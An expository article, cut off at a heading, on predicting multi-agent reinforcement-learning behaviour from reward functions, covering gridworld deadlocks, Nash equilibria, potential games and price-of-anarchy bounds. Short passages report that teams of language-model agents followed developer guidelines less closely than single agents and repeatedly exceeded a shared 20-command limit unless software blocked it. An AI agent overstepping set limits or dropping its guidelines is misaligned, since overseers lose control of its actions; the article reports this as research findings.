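# Predicting what several AI agents will do from their reward functions

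## The question, and the steps between a reward and behaviour

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that act in the same environment. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, instead of specifying what an agent should do in each situation. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent by trial and error until it collects a high total reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) applies this method to a multi-agent system in which each agent has its own reward function. A designer would like to predict from those functions, before running anything, what the agents will do together. Most of the tools for this come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers often call joint behaviour emergent when nobody can infer it by examining each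 agent separately.

### Two small grids

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a very simple environment called two-rooms, in which a wall with one door splits a grid. One agent starts in each room and has to reach a target in the other. Its reward is -1 for every step and 50 for reaching the target, so an agent on its own does best by taking the shortest route. It observes only its own position and that of its target. The researchers trained each agent alone and then ran the two together, much as a factory might combine machines from different vendors. Both agents start at the same distance from the door, so they arrive at the same moment and block each other. When the run stops at its limit of 30 steps, neither agent has reached its target.

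The failure in their coin-quadrant environment is milder. Two agents have to collect coins laid out on a quarter circle. The left agent is equally far from the upper-left and lower-right coins, and the other agent is closer to the lower-right one. If the left agent happens to head for the lower-right coin, the other agent gets there first, and the same thing happens at the coins that follow. In the run the paper illustrates, one agent collected all five coins in 20 steps while the other trailed behind and collected none.

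Both failures appeared with learning agents and with planning agents, which compute a short tour from the map and the step costs, so the failures do not seem specific to neural networks. *SRMT* (2025), a study of pathfinding agents with a shared memory, also uses this layout to test coordination, with two agents that start in opposite rooms and have to pass through a narrow corridor.

Altmann and colleagues define emergence with a specification $\mathcal{F}$, a yes-or-no test of whether behaviour is acceptable. Write $\pi_i$ for the behaviour of agent $i$ and $\pi$ for the behaviour of the whole group. A property is emergent when

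$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N),$$

that is, when testing the group gives a different answer from testing every agent separately and requiring all of them to pass. In two-rooms each agent passes alone and the pair fails. The paper traces this to the way designers divide up a task. The designer has a global specification $\mathcal{F}^*$ in mind, but each agent needs a local one, $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_i$, and the local ones taken together only approximate $\mathcal{F}^*$. One reason is that a designer can usually simulate what a set of joint actions will lead to but cannot run the calculation backwards, from a joint result to the right individual actions. Training then adds a further error, because a trained agent typically satisfies even its local specification only most of the time.

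The paper classes its subject as a type of emergence that it calls non-predictable. That seems too strong for these two grids, because anyone who knows the map, the reward and that each agent trained alone can predict the collision by counting cells. The definition covers behaviour that depends on interaction, and some of that behaviour is easy to predict.

A recent parallel comes from language-model agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single models with teams built from the same model on 12 consultancy and software tasks. On average, the teams did better on the business goal but followed the developer's published guidelines less closely. For one model, Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a 1–7 scale of adherence, and 2.27 points higher once the researchers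 removed all refusals. They attribute the gap to agents dropping the whole task's constraints when they work on narrow sub-problems, and to aligned agents failing to correct misaligned ones. The results are evidence that good conduct does not automatically carry over from individual agents to a team, though the researchers chose tasks in which business goals and guidelines conflict. Because they did not train the agents on a reward for those tasks, the study provides little evidence about what a designer could have predicted from rewards.

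### Repairing the grids

Altmann and colleagues used different remedies for the two types of agent. For the planning agents, they changed the reward. In the coin grid, they replaced the flat -1 per step with $-0.55 - 0.05y$, where $y$ is the agent's vertical coordinate, which broke the tie and sent the left agent up. In two-rooms, they needed a non-linear distortion of the step penalties so that the two routes with the lowest total penalty no longer reached the door at the same time. For the learning agents, they left the step and target rewards alone and changed the observations. In the coin grid, an agent counted a coin as farther away if the other agent stood on the path to it. In two-rooms, one agent received an extra target to visit first whenever the two agents were equally far from their goals.

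The deadlock disappeared. The learning agents finished in a mean of 13 steps and the planning agents in 16.8. The researchers also generated 20 random coin layouts. The chasing problem occurred in 15 of them, and the remedies saved at least four steps on average. Training was less reliable. Only six of ten runs converged in two-rooms, and nine of ten in the coin grid. The researchers designed each fix after seeing the failure, with full knowledge of a tiny map. The results show that a small change can repair a known problem, which is much easier than finding the problem in advance.

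### Basic terms

Explaining what a reward does and does not determine requires a few definitions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives them in the terms of both fields.

A Markov game is a model in which several agents act in a shared, changing state and each receives its own reward:

$$G = (\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \mathcal{T}, \{\mathcal{R}_i\}, \gamma, b_0).$$

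The symbols stand for the agents, the states, each agent's actions, the rule for how the agents' joint actions change the state, each agent's reward, a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and the distribution of starting states. With a single agent, this is the Markov decision process used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. If the agent sees the whole state, $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ is the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. Together, the agents' policies form the joint policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ means everyone's policy except agent $i$'s. The value $V_i(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that agent $i$ can expect under $\pi$.

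A best response is the policy that earns an agent most, given what the others do:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

$$\pi_i^* \in BR_i(\pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Learning dynamics are the way policies change over time as each agent learns. For agents that adjust their parameters $\theta_i$ by following the gradient of their own reward with step size $\eta$,

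$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \theta_i^t + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_i} V_i(\theta^t).$$

Here $\theta^t$ contains every agent's parameters, so each agent's update changes the problem that the others face. As Garrido-Merchán points out, an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem only while the others stay fixed. When they all learn at once, there is generally no single quantity that training increases.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the equilibrium condition. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. This makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium, even though both agents would get more if both cooperated. Game theorists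 call this kind of situation a social dilemma.

Garrido-Merchán also says that game theorists treat an equilibrium as a consistent description of rational agents, without claiming that anyone will reach it, while reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat it as the point where an algorithm should end up.

Two-rooms shows how far apart these can be. A useful measure is the deviation gain, which *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, uses to quantify misaligned incentives. It is the most that one agent could add to its own reward by changing its policy while the others keep theirs:

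$$g_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi).$$

At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. In the deadlock, each agent loses a point per step for 30 steps and ends with -30. In the repaired runs with learning agents, one agent made a two-step detour while the other went straight ahead, and the detouring agent reached its target at step 13. Under the original reward, ignoring discounting, that is worth about 50 - 13 = 37. One agent acting alone could therefore have gained at least about 67, so the deadlock is far from an equilibrium of the two-agent game. A designer who had solved that game correctly would have ruled out the deadlock, but the agents would have deadlocked anyway because each had learned a best response to an empty grid. The chasing agent could also gain by changing its behaviour alone, since it collects nothing while the upper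 coins are available.

### From the goal to the behaviour

The example suggests distinguishing four things: the designer's intended goal, the reward the designer writes down, the outcomes that are stable under that reward, and the agents' behaviour after training. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar distinction for single systems, between the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective, and what the system does. Stable outcomes need to be added when there are several agents, because what is best for one agent depends on what the others do. Even perfect optimisers may therefore not end up with the joint behaviour that is best by any common standard.

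The intended goal may be unclear even before anyone writes a reward. Altmann and colleagues assume a perfect global specification for the sake of argument, but concede that designers rarely have one. One of Shen and colleagues' software tasks is a treatment policy for intensive care that should cost little and miss few cases of sepsis. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. Until someone decides how many missed cases a given saving is worth, there is no definite goal to compare the agents' behaviour with.

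The written reward may fail to express the designer's goal even when that goal is clear. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward function (one that does not depend on earlier history) can express. For example, suppose a single agent visits two states and can take action $a$ or $b$ in each, and the designer will accept $a$ in both or $b$ in both, but not a mixture. Any Markov reward that makes both accepted patterns optimal has to make $a$ and $b$ equally good in each state, so the mixtures are optimal too. With several agents, the designer also has to divide the goal among them. In the coin grid, the designer wants all the coins collected quickly, but each agent's reward counts only the coins it picks up itself. An agent can therefore gain by beating the other to a coin even when this saves no time.

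Testers can look for this gap by scoring agents twice, once with the reward function and once with a performance function that the agent never sees. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) includes a performance function for each of its environments. Leike and colleagues call it a specification problem when the two functions differ, and a robustness problem when they match and the agent still fails. By that definition, the two-rooms deadlock looks like a robustness problem, because the agents do badly by their own reward. Altmann and colleagues call it insufficient specification because they count the observations and the rest of the game as part of the specification. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it affects where a designer would look for the fault.

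The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, may be bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In other cases there may be several equilibria, with nothing in the rewards to determine which one the agents reach. Two-rooms, for example, has one equilibrium in which the left agent gives way and another in which the right agent does.

After training, agents can behave in ways that match none of the stable outcomes. They may have trained under conditions that differ from those in which they run, as in both grids, their learning may never settle, or an agent may have acquired aims that differ from its reward. Agents may also lack information they need. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that a policy can always choose a valid action exactly when, for every observation, all the situations that could produce it share a valid action. Suppose the right-hand agent in two-rooms always heads straight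 for the door, and the left-hand agent must always finish as fast as it can. The left-hand agent should go straight in an empty grid and make a detour when the other agent is present. It cannot see the other agent, so the two situations look the same to it and no policy is right in both, whatever the reward. The planning agents with distorted step costs did get through, but their costs depend only on position, so they would also take the longer way round in an empty grid.

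Giving agents more information is not always enough either. Heng gave a team of three language-model agents a shared limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded it in all five runs without a visible running count, and in four of five runs with one. When the surrounding software blocked the 21st command, no run went over. Five runs per condition is a very small sample, but that matters little for the last result because the software made a breach impossible.

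### How much a prediction claims

Predictions from rewards vary a good deal in ambition. Let $E$ be the set of joint policies that remain possible, given the rewards and whatever the designer knows about training. An exact prediction names the joint policy, which requires that $E$ contain a single member (or several that do not differ in practice). A weaker prediction names a property that every member of $E$ shares, for instance that the agents will specialise in different jobs. Weaker still is a bound on how bad things can get:

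$$\min_{\pi \in E} W(\pi) \geq c,$$

where $W$ measures how well the group does and $c$ is some guaranteed level. The best-known bounds of this sort concern the price of anarchy, the loss from letting agents choose independently when a central planner could have chosen for all of them.

In two-rooms, an exact prediction would give each agent's route cell by cell, including which agent gives way. An example of a property is that one agent will give way, and an example of a bound is that both will arrive within 20 steps. The bound might be enough for a warehouse operator. A designer can sometimes prove a bound even when they can't make an exact prediction, because the proof doesn't require knowing which agent gives way.

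The exact prediction, the property and the bound all depend on choosing the right $E$. If a designer uses the Nash equilibria of the two-agent game as $E$, but each agent trained alone, all three are wrong.

The evidence for such predictions comes from proofs, experiments and observations of systems in use. A proof covers every game that meets its assumptions, including games that nobody has run. But many proofs concern only which outcomes are stable, and those about learning usually assume a specific, fairly simple learning rule. In an experiment, the researcher sets the reward and observes the behaviour. A single clear counterexample can refute a general claim, but agreement in a few small environments supports one only weakly. The number of training runs also matters, as the four runs that failed to converge in two-rooms suggest. Market observations and incident reports concern real systems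 with real stakes, but outsiders usually do not know what those systems' rewards were. They may therefore be able to establish how the agents behaved but not whether anyone could have predicted it from the rewards.

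## Proofs that some reward structures settle the outcome

In some classes of game, the payoffs shrink $E$, the set of joint policies that a designer has to treat as possible, to one member or a few similar ones. At best, a proof identifies the joint action. In less favourable classes, a proof may give only each agent's payoff, a short list of points where learning can stop, or a limit on how much the group loses. Each proof also assumes something about the agents, so a designer has to check the agents as well as the game.

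### Dominance

An action is strictly dominant when it earns its agent more than any other action, whatever the other agents do:

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) > u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } a_i \neq a_i^* \text{ and all } a_{-i}.$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff and $a_{-i}$ the others' actions. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. If every agent has a strictly dominant action, the designer can predict the joint action exactly. Each agent has to find the action that earns it most, but it does not need to know the others' rewards or guess what they will do. It could even train beside a partner that never moves, because the dominant action is best against every behaviour, including that one.

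A designer can sometimes get an equally exact prediction when only some agents have dominant actions. Suppose one warehouse robot earns more in the left aisle whatever a second robot does, while the second earns more in whichever aisle the first is not using. The second robot has no dominant action. But once the designer rules out the right aisle for the first robot, the second earns less in the left aisle, so only one joint action remains. In this procedure, called iterated elimination, the designer deletes every action that does worse than some alternative against all the remaining actions of the others, and repeats until no more can be deleted. If a single joint action survives, it is the only Nash equilibrium. This prediction requires more of the agents than one where every agent has a dominant action, because the second robot has to keep adjusting until it responds to what the first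 does after training, and each later deletion depends on the earlier ones.

Elimination often stops before it leaves a single outcome, but in a supermodular game it still narrows the possibilities. In these games, raising one agent's action never reduces what the others gain by raising theirs, as with effort on a shared project. As Garrido-Merchán explains, elimination then leaves only the actions between a lowest and a highest equilibrium. A designer can find the lowest equilibrium by starting every agent at its smallest action and letting them all best-respond repeatedly, and the highest by starting from the largest. If the two runs finish at the same point, the game has only one equilibrium.

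To check for dominance in a one-shot game, a designer compares entries in a payoff table. With ten agents and five actions each, comparing just two actions of one agent involves $5^9$, or nearly two million, combinations of the others' actions. For larger systems, the designer would want an argument from the reward formula instead of a table.

In a Markov game, an action that is dominant at every step does not guarantee a dominant policy, so the comparison has to cover whole policies. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) includes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the state records whether both agents cooperated in the previous round. Each agent receives −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both betray. If only one betrays, it receives 0 and its partner receives −3. Betrayal is therefore dominant within a round. But suppose the record is always accurate and the partner cooperates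 only while the state shows mutual cooperation. With a discount of 0.95, cooperating forever is worth $-1/0.05 = -20$, whereas betraying forever is worth $0 - 2(0.95)/0.05 = -38$. Constant betrayal is therefore not a dominant policy, and the game has a second equilibrium in which both agents cooperate conditionally.

### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one agent gains the other loses, so $V_2 = -V_1$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that any such one-shot game with finitely many actions has a value $v$:

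$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = v.$$

Agent 1 can guarantee itself at least $v$, and agent 2 can hold it to no more than $v$. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) notes that this also holds for two-agent zero-sum Markov games.

There may be many equilibria, but they all have this value. Take two of them, $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and $(\pi_1', \pi_2')$. Agent 1 cannot gain by leaving the first and agent 2 cannot gain by leaving the second, so

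$$V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) \geq V_1(\pi_1', \pi_2) \geq V_1(\pi_1', \pi_2').$$

Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so the payoffs are equal. In matching pennies, for example, two agents each choose heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The value is 0, and each agent should choose at random with equal odds. If one agent had a second button for heads, it could divide its heads choices between the two buttons in any proportion. The designer could no longer predict how often it would press each heads button, but the value would still be 0.

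If agent 1 plays a policy that achieves the maximum above, it expects at least $v$ whatever its opponent does. To predict exactly $v$, a designer has to assume that both agents play optimally, and learning agents may do so only on average. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with fictitious play, a learning rule in which each agent best-responds to how often its opponent has chosen each action so far. After 20,000 rounds of matching pennies, both agents had chosen heads 50.25% of the time, very close to the equilibrium. But in every round each agent had a definite next move, and an opponent who knew it could have won every time. The final policies from such a run would therefore be far from the equilibrium if a designer saved and deployed them.

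To check whether a game belongs to this class, the designer adds the two rewards for every state and joint action and sees whether the total is always the same (a constant other than zero only shifts the value). The coin grid described earlier fails, even though a coin that one agent takes is lost to the other, because the step penalty gives both agents a reason to finish early. The game must also have exactly two agents. Adding an idle agent that receives minus the sum of the other two rewards turns the prisoner's dilemma into a three-player zero-sum game without making the original two agents any easier to predict.

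### Potential games

Many systems that designers build contain a mixture of common and conflicting interests. Some of these are potential games, in which one function over joint actions tracks every agent's gain from changing its own action. A game is an exact potential game when there is a function $\Phi$ such that, whenever the agents are at a joint action $a$ and agent $i$ alone switches to another action $b_i$,

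$$u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a) = \Phi(b_i, a_{-i}) - \Phi(a).$$

For example, two drivers each choose between road A and road B. Each driver's travel time is $x$ on road A when $x$ drivers use it, and $1.5x$ on road B. For each road, we add the travel time with one driver on it, the travel time with two, and so on up to the number using it. The potential is the sum of the two roads' totals.

| Choice | Cost to each driver | Total cost | Potential |
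|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 2 and 2 | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| One on each | 1 on A, 1.5 on B | 2.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
| Both on B | 3 and 3 | 6 | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 |

These are costs, so each driver tries to lower its own. If both are on A and one switches to B, its cost falls from 2 to 1.5 and the potential also falls by 0.5. If both are on B and one switches to A, its cost falls from 3 to 1 and the potential also falls by 2. If they are on different roads, either driver would raise both its own cost and the potential by switching. The prediction is therefore one driver per road, but the costs don't determine which driver takes A.

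This process must stop because each time an agent improves its own payoff by changing its action alone, $\Phi$ rises (or falls, for costs). The agents can therefore never return to an earlier joint action, and there are only finitely many of them. When no agent can improve any further, the agents are by definition at a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The process stops whatever order the agents move in, even if they don't always make their best available improvement.

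The drivers may never settle if they both move at once. Suppose both start on A. Each sees that B would cost 1.5 and switches, so both end up with a cost of 3. Each then sees that A would cost 1, and both switch back. They can repeat this forever, even though the game's potential guarantees that they would settle after a single move if they took turns.

The potential also shows that an equilibrium missing from the table is fragile. In this equilibrium, each driver takes A with probability 0.8. Both roads then have an expected cost of 1.8, so neither driver can gain by changing. The drivers would share a road on 68% of days, which contradicts the prediction of one driver per road. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that an equilibrium of a potential game in which every agent gives every action positive probability is a saddle point of the potential, unless the potential is constant.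 The expected potential at this equilibrium is 2.9. It drops to 2.875 if one driver's probability of taking A rises to 0.9 and the other's falls to 0.7, and learners that follow their own gradients then continue to move their probabilities apart.

Some learning rules favour particular equilibria. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time revises its action, usually choosing a better one but occasionally making a mistake. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) reviews the classical result that, as mistakes become rare, this rule spends almost all its time at the joint actions with the best potential. This result does not predict which split the two drivers will settle on, because both splits have a potential of 2.5. The joint action with the best potential is also not always the best one for the agents. With the payoffs given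 earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when one agent defects, and 3 for mutual defection. Some potential games have both good and bad equilibria. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters do best if they hunt together, but each is safer hunting alone.

A designer can test for a potential without finding one. Start at any joint action and let agent $i$ change its action, then agent $j$, then let $i$ change back, and then let $j$ change back. At each step, record the change in the payoff of the agent that moved. As *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (2024) explains, the game has an exact potential if and only if these four changes add up to zero around every such loop. For the drivers, starting with both on A, the changes in cost are -0.5, +2, -2 and +0.5, which add up to zero. In matching pennies, the agent that moves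 can gain 2 at every step, for a total of 8, so the game has no exact potential. *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (2016) gives an equivalent test that needs fewer calculations. For two agents, it checks a function of two variables instead of four.

A game has an ordinal potential when some function $\Phi$ rises exactly when the agent that moves gains, though not necessarily by the same amount. The stopping argument still works because it depends only on the direction of each change. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) states the corresponding test, which is that a sequence of moves never returns to its starting point if no move leaves the mover worse off and at least one leaves the mover better off.

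A designer may recognise that a game has a potential without running a test. If all agents in a one-shot game receive the same payoff, that payoff is a potential. A road network also has a potential if the travel time on each road depends only on how many drivers use it. A designer who is free to choose the rewards can choose ones that give the game a potential.

### Potential games with a changing state

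Most reinforcement learning takes place in environments where actions change the state. Leonardos and colleagues call a Markov game a Markov potential game if there is a function $\Phi_s$ over joint policies such that, from every starting state $s$,

$$V_{i,s}(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_{i,s}(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

The definition is the same as before, with policies in place of actions and long-run value in place of payoff. The slope of an agent's value with respect to its own policy equals the slope of $\Phi$ in the same direction. So when each agent follows the slope of its own value upward, together they increase $\Phi$, although none of them can observe it. Unlike the two drivers, they can update simultaneously if their steps are small enough.

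Leonardos and colleagues use this to prove that independent policy-gradient learners reach an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing alone. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, agents that see the whole state, and policies that store a separate probability for each action in each state. All the agents must use the same gradient method with a sufficiently small step, and training must reach every state that matters. With exact gradients, the number of updates grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. If the agents estimate gradients from play, they must also keep exploring, and the number grows as $1/\epsilon^6$. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reduces this to about $1/\epsilon^{4.5}$ episodes for games of fixed length, with agents that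 observe only the state and their own actions and rewards.

These assumptions exclude a lot of current practice, because neural networks do not have a separate entry for each state and many agents see only part of the state. The guarantees are also very loose. For two agents with two actions each, two states, a discount of 0.95 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exact-gradient formula allows at least 39 billion updates times a bound on the size of the potential. Training may well be far quicker than this, but a designer could not use the theorem to decide when to stop.

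The theorem does not identify which equilibrium the agents will reach either. *Gradient play in stochastic games* includes a game in which two agents with identical rewards try to join the same network, and one network gives twice the reward of the other. The game has 13 strict equilibria, meaning that an agent does worse if it alone changes its policy. Runs that started from different policies ended at different equilibria, with different total rewards.

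Checking the rewards at each state separately is not enough to show that a Markov game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues give a counterexample with two states. In state 0, agent A receives 2 and agent B receives 0, whatever they do. In state 1, A receives 0 and B receives 2. Each state on its own is a potential game, because actions do not affect the immediate reward. But each agent also chooses 0 or 1, and the state changes when exactly one of them chooses 1. A wants to be in state 0 and B wants to be in state 1, so they are playing matching pennies over the next state. If A plans a definite action in state 0, B can choose one that moves them to state 1, and A would then do better by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium in definite actions, whereas every Markov potential game has one. The two rewards always add up to 2, so a designer could use the zero-sum results instead.

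The repeated prisoner's dilemma also has no potential over whole policies, even though its reward table has one and never changes. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows this with the loop test. The loop starts with agent 1 always betraying and agent 2 cooperating conditionally. Agent 1 switches to conditional cooperation, agent 2 to unconditional cooperation, agent 1 back to constant betrayal, and agent 2 back to conditional cooperation. With the discount of 0.95, the agent that switches gains 18, 0, 20 and 19 in turn. (The paper describes all four gains as strictly positive, but the second is zero because that switch doesn't change either agent's actions.) The gains add up to 57, but they would have to add up to zero if a potential existed.

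Some Markov potential games also include a state where the rewards are purely competitive. Leonardos and colleagues construct one in which the next state gives each agent a reward equal, after discounting, to what the other has just received, so their interests coincide over the two steps.

Several conditions are sufficient. One is that all agents share the same reward at every state. Another is that each state is a potential game and the agents' actions don't affect how the state changes. *Gradient play in stochastic games* adds a case that applies more widely in practice, in which each agent has its own local state, affects only that state, and chooses its actions using only what it sees there. Each agent's reward must then be a common function plus a term that depends only on the other agents. Wireless devices that share a channel are an example, with each device's battery level as its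 local state. Garrido-Merchán also lists the condition that each agent's reward is a shared reward plus a term that depends on the state and the agent's own action. This condition is not sufficient as stated, because the two-state game above has this form, with a shared reward of zero.

If none of these conditions applies, a designer can simulate loops of policy changes. A single loop with a non-zero total rules out an exact potential, but finding only loops that total zero doesn't prove that an exact potential exists, however many the designer simulates.

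The alternative is to accept an approximate potential. *Markov α-Potential Games* (2023) defines $\alpha$ as a limit on the mismatch between an agent's gain and the change in $\Phi$, so an exact Markov potential game has $\alpha = 0$. A policy that maximises $\Phi$ is then an approximate equilibrium. In *Markov Population Potential Game*, Liu, Zhang and Yao (2026) note that every finite Markov game fits this framework for some $\alpha$, but $\alpha$ may be arbitrarily large, so a designer learns nothing from the fact that a game fits. They regard the known conditions for exact potentials as too restrictive for general transport systems. For large populations of identical travellers, they derive separate conditions on the rewards and on how the state changes. Transport models often meet the reward condition but generally not the condition on state changes. When only the reward condition holds,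 their method still finds an approximate equilibrium, with computable limits on the error. Those limits are probably more useful to a designer than knowing only whether a game has an exact potential.

### Bounds on the loss: the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much is lost when agents choose independently. It is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a central planner could achieve.

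The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. A large number of drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic, travel between two towns. One road always takes an hour. The other takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. The second road never takes more than an hour, so everyone uses it, and everyone spends an hour. A planner would choose $x$ to minimise the average time, $x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1$. The minimum is at $x = 1/2$, where half the drivers take half an hour, the rest take an hour, and the average is $3/4$ of an hour. The price of anarchy is $1/(3/4) = 4/3$.

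Tim Roughgarden's smoothness argument produces bounds of this kind for whole classes of game. Let $J_i(a)$ be agent $i$'s cost and $C(a)$ the total. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth, with $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu < 1$, if for every pair of joint actions $a$ and $a'$,

$$\sum_i J_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \leq \lambda C(a') + \mu C(a).$$

The left side imagines each agent in turn switching to its part of $a'$ while the others stay at $a$, and adds up what the switchers would pay. Now let $a$ be an equilibrium and $a'$ the planner's optimum, $a^*$. No agent can lower its cost by switching, so $C(a)$ is at most the left side, and hence $C(a) \leq \lambda C(a^*) + \mu C(a)$. Rearranging gives

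$$C(a) \leq \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(a^*).$$

*Learning in Games* (2016) lists $\lambda$ and $\mu$ for some familiar classes of games. When the travel time on each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to traffic, and each driver is negligible, $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 1/4$. The bound is 4/3, so no network of this kind, however large, does worse than Pigou's two roads. With a finite number of drivers, $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, and the bound is 2.5.

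The equilibrium assumption enters this proof at one point only, where no agent can gain by switching to its part of $a^*$. Roughgarden saw that a weaker condition on average behaviour would do the same job, as *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (2015) recounts. An agent's regret $R_i(T)$ is how much less it would have paid over $T$ rounds had it used the best single action throughout, with the others behaving as they did. Adding the smoothness inequality over the rounds gives

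$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(a^t) \leq \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(a^*) + \frac{1}{(1-\mu)T}\sum_i R_i(T).$$

If each agent's average regret goes to zero, the last term vanishes and the average cost satisfies the same bound, even if the agents' actions never settle. The agents do not have to know the game or one another's costs.

But the regret condition excludes some agents. The two drivers who keep switching together between A and B pay 2 and 3 on alternate days, an average of 2.5. Either could have paid an average of 1.5 by staying on A. Their regret is 1 per day and does not shrink, so the theorem does not apply to them. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016), a survey, notes that fictitious play is not guaranteed to have vanishing regret either. A designer therefore has to know the learning rule, or measure regret in recorded play by computing what each fixed action would have earned.

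The bound can also be much higher than the actual ratio. For the two drivers, it allows a total cost of 2.5 times the optimum, but they reach the optimum when they take different roads. Even in the equilibrium where both randomise, the expected total cost is $3.6/2.5 = 1.44$ times the optimum.

A designer can look for a bound in a new system by writing the smoothness inequality for every pair of joint actions and searching for the values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ that give the best bound. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) formulates this search as a linear program, which standard software can solve. The number of inequalities grows with the square of the number of joint actions, so for large systems the designer has to rely on a known class such as road networks. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out that the method also does not apply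 if the agents' individual costs add up to less than the system's cost at even one joint action. This may well happen when agents are not charged for some of the harm they cause, such as delays to people outside the system.

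## Predicting from a team reward whether agents will specialise

When every agent in a team receives the same reward, that reward is a potential, and no agent can gain at another's expense. A designer may still want to know whether the agents will all do the same thing or divide the work, because this affects whether they should share one neural network. Sharing usually lets agents learn from less data, but makes it harder for them to take on different roles. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) shows that for a large class of team rewards, the shape of the reward formula determines whether a team can gain by specialising. With this result, a designer can predict a property of the joint policy, but not which agent will take which job.

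### Scoring the tasks and combining the scores

Suppose $N$ agents spread their effort over $M$ tasks. Agent $i$ puts effort $r_{ij} \geq 0$ into task $j$, and its efforts add up to at most 1. Effort can stand for any measurable contribution, such as troops sent to a battlefield or closeness to a goal. Let $A$ be the table of all efforts, with a row for each agent and a column $a_j$ for each task. An inner function $T_j$ turns the efforts in column $j$ into a score for that task, and an outer function $U$ combines the scores into the team's reward:

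$$R(A) = U\big(T_1(a_1), \dots, T_M(a_M)\big).$$

Both functions must be symmetric, which for the inner function means that it doesn't matter which agent supplies an effort. Neither function may decrease when one of its inputs increases.

In a homogeneous team, every agent splits its effort in the same way. In a heterogeneous team, each agent can choose its own split. The heterogeneity gain is the difference between the best rewards the two kinds of team can achieve:

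$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}.$$

It cannot be negative, because a heterogeneous team is free to choose identical splits.

For example, suppose four agents have to search four rooms, and each room needs only one agent. The score for a room is the highest effort that any agent puts into it, so the inner function is the maximum. If the designer wants every room searched, the outer function can be the minimum, which makes the team's reward equal to its lowest room score. Agents that all use the same split $(c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4)$ get a score of $c_j$ in room $j$. The lowest of four numbers that add up to 1 is at most 1/4, so $R_{\text{hom}} = 1/4$. If each agent instead puts all its effort into a different room, every room scores 1, so $R_{\text{het}} = 1$ and the gain is 0.75.

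### Majorization and Schur-convexity

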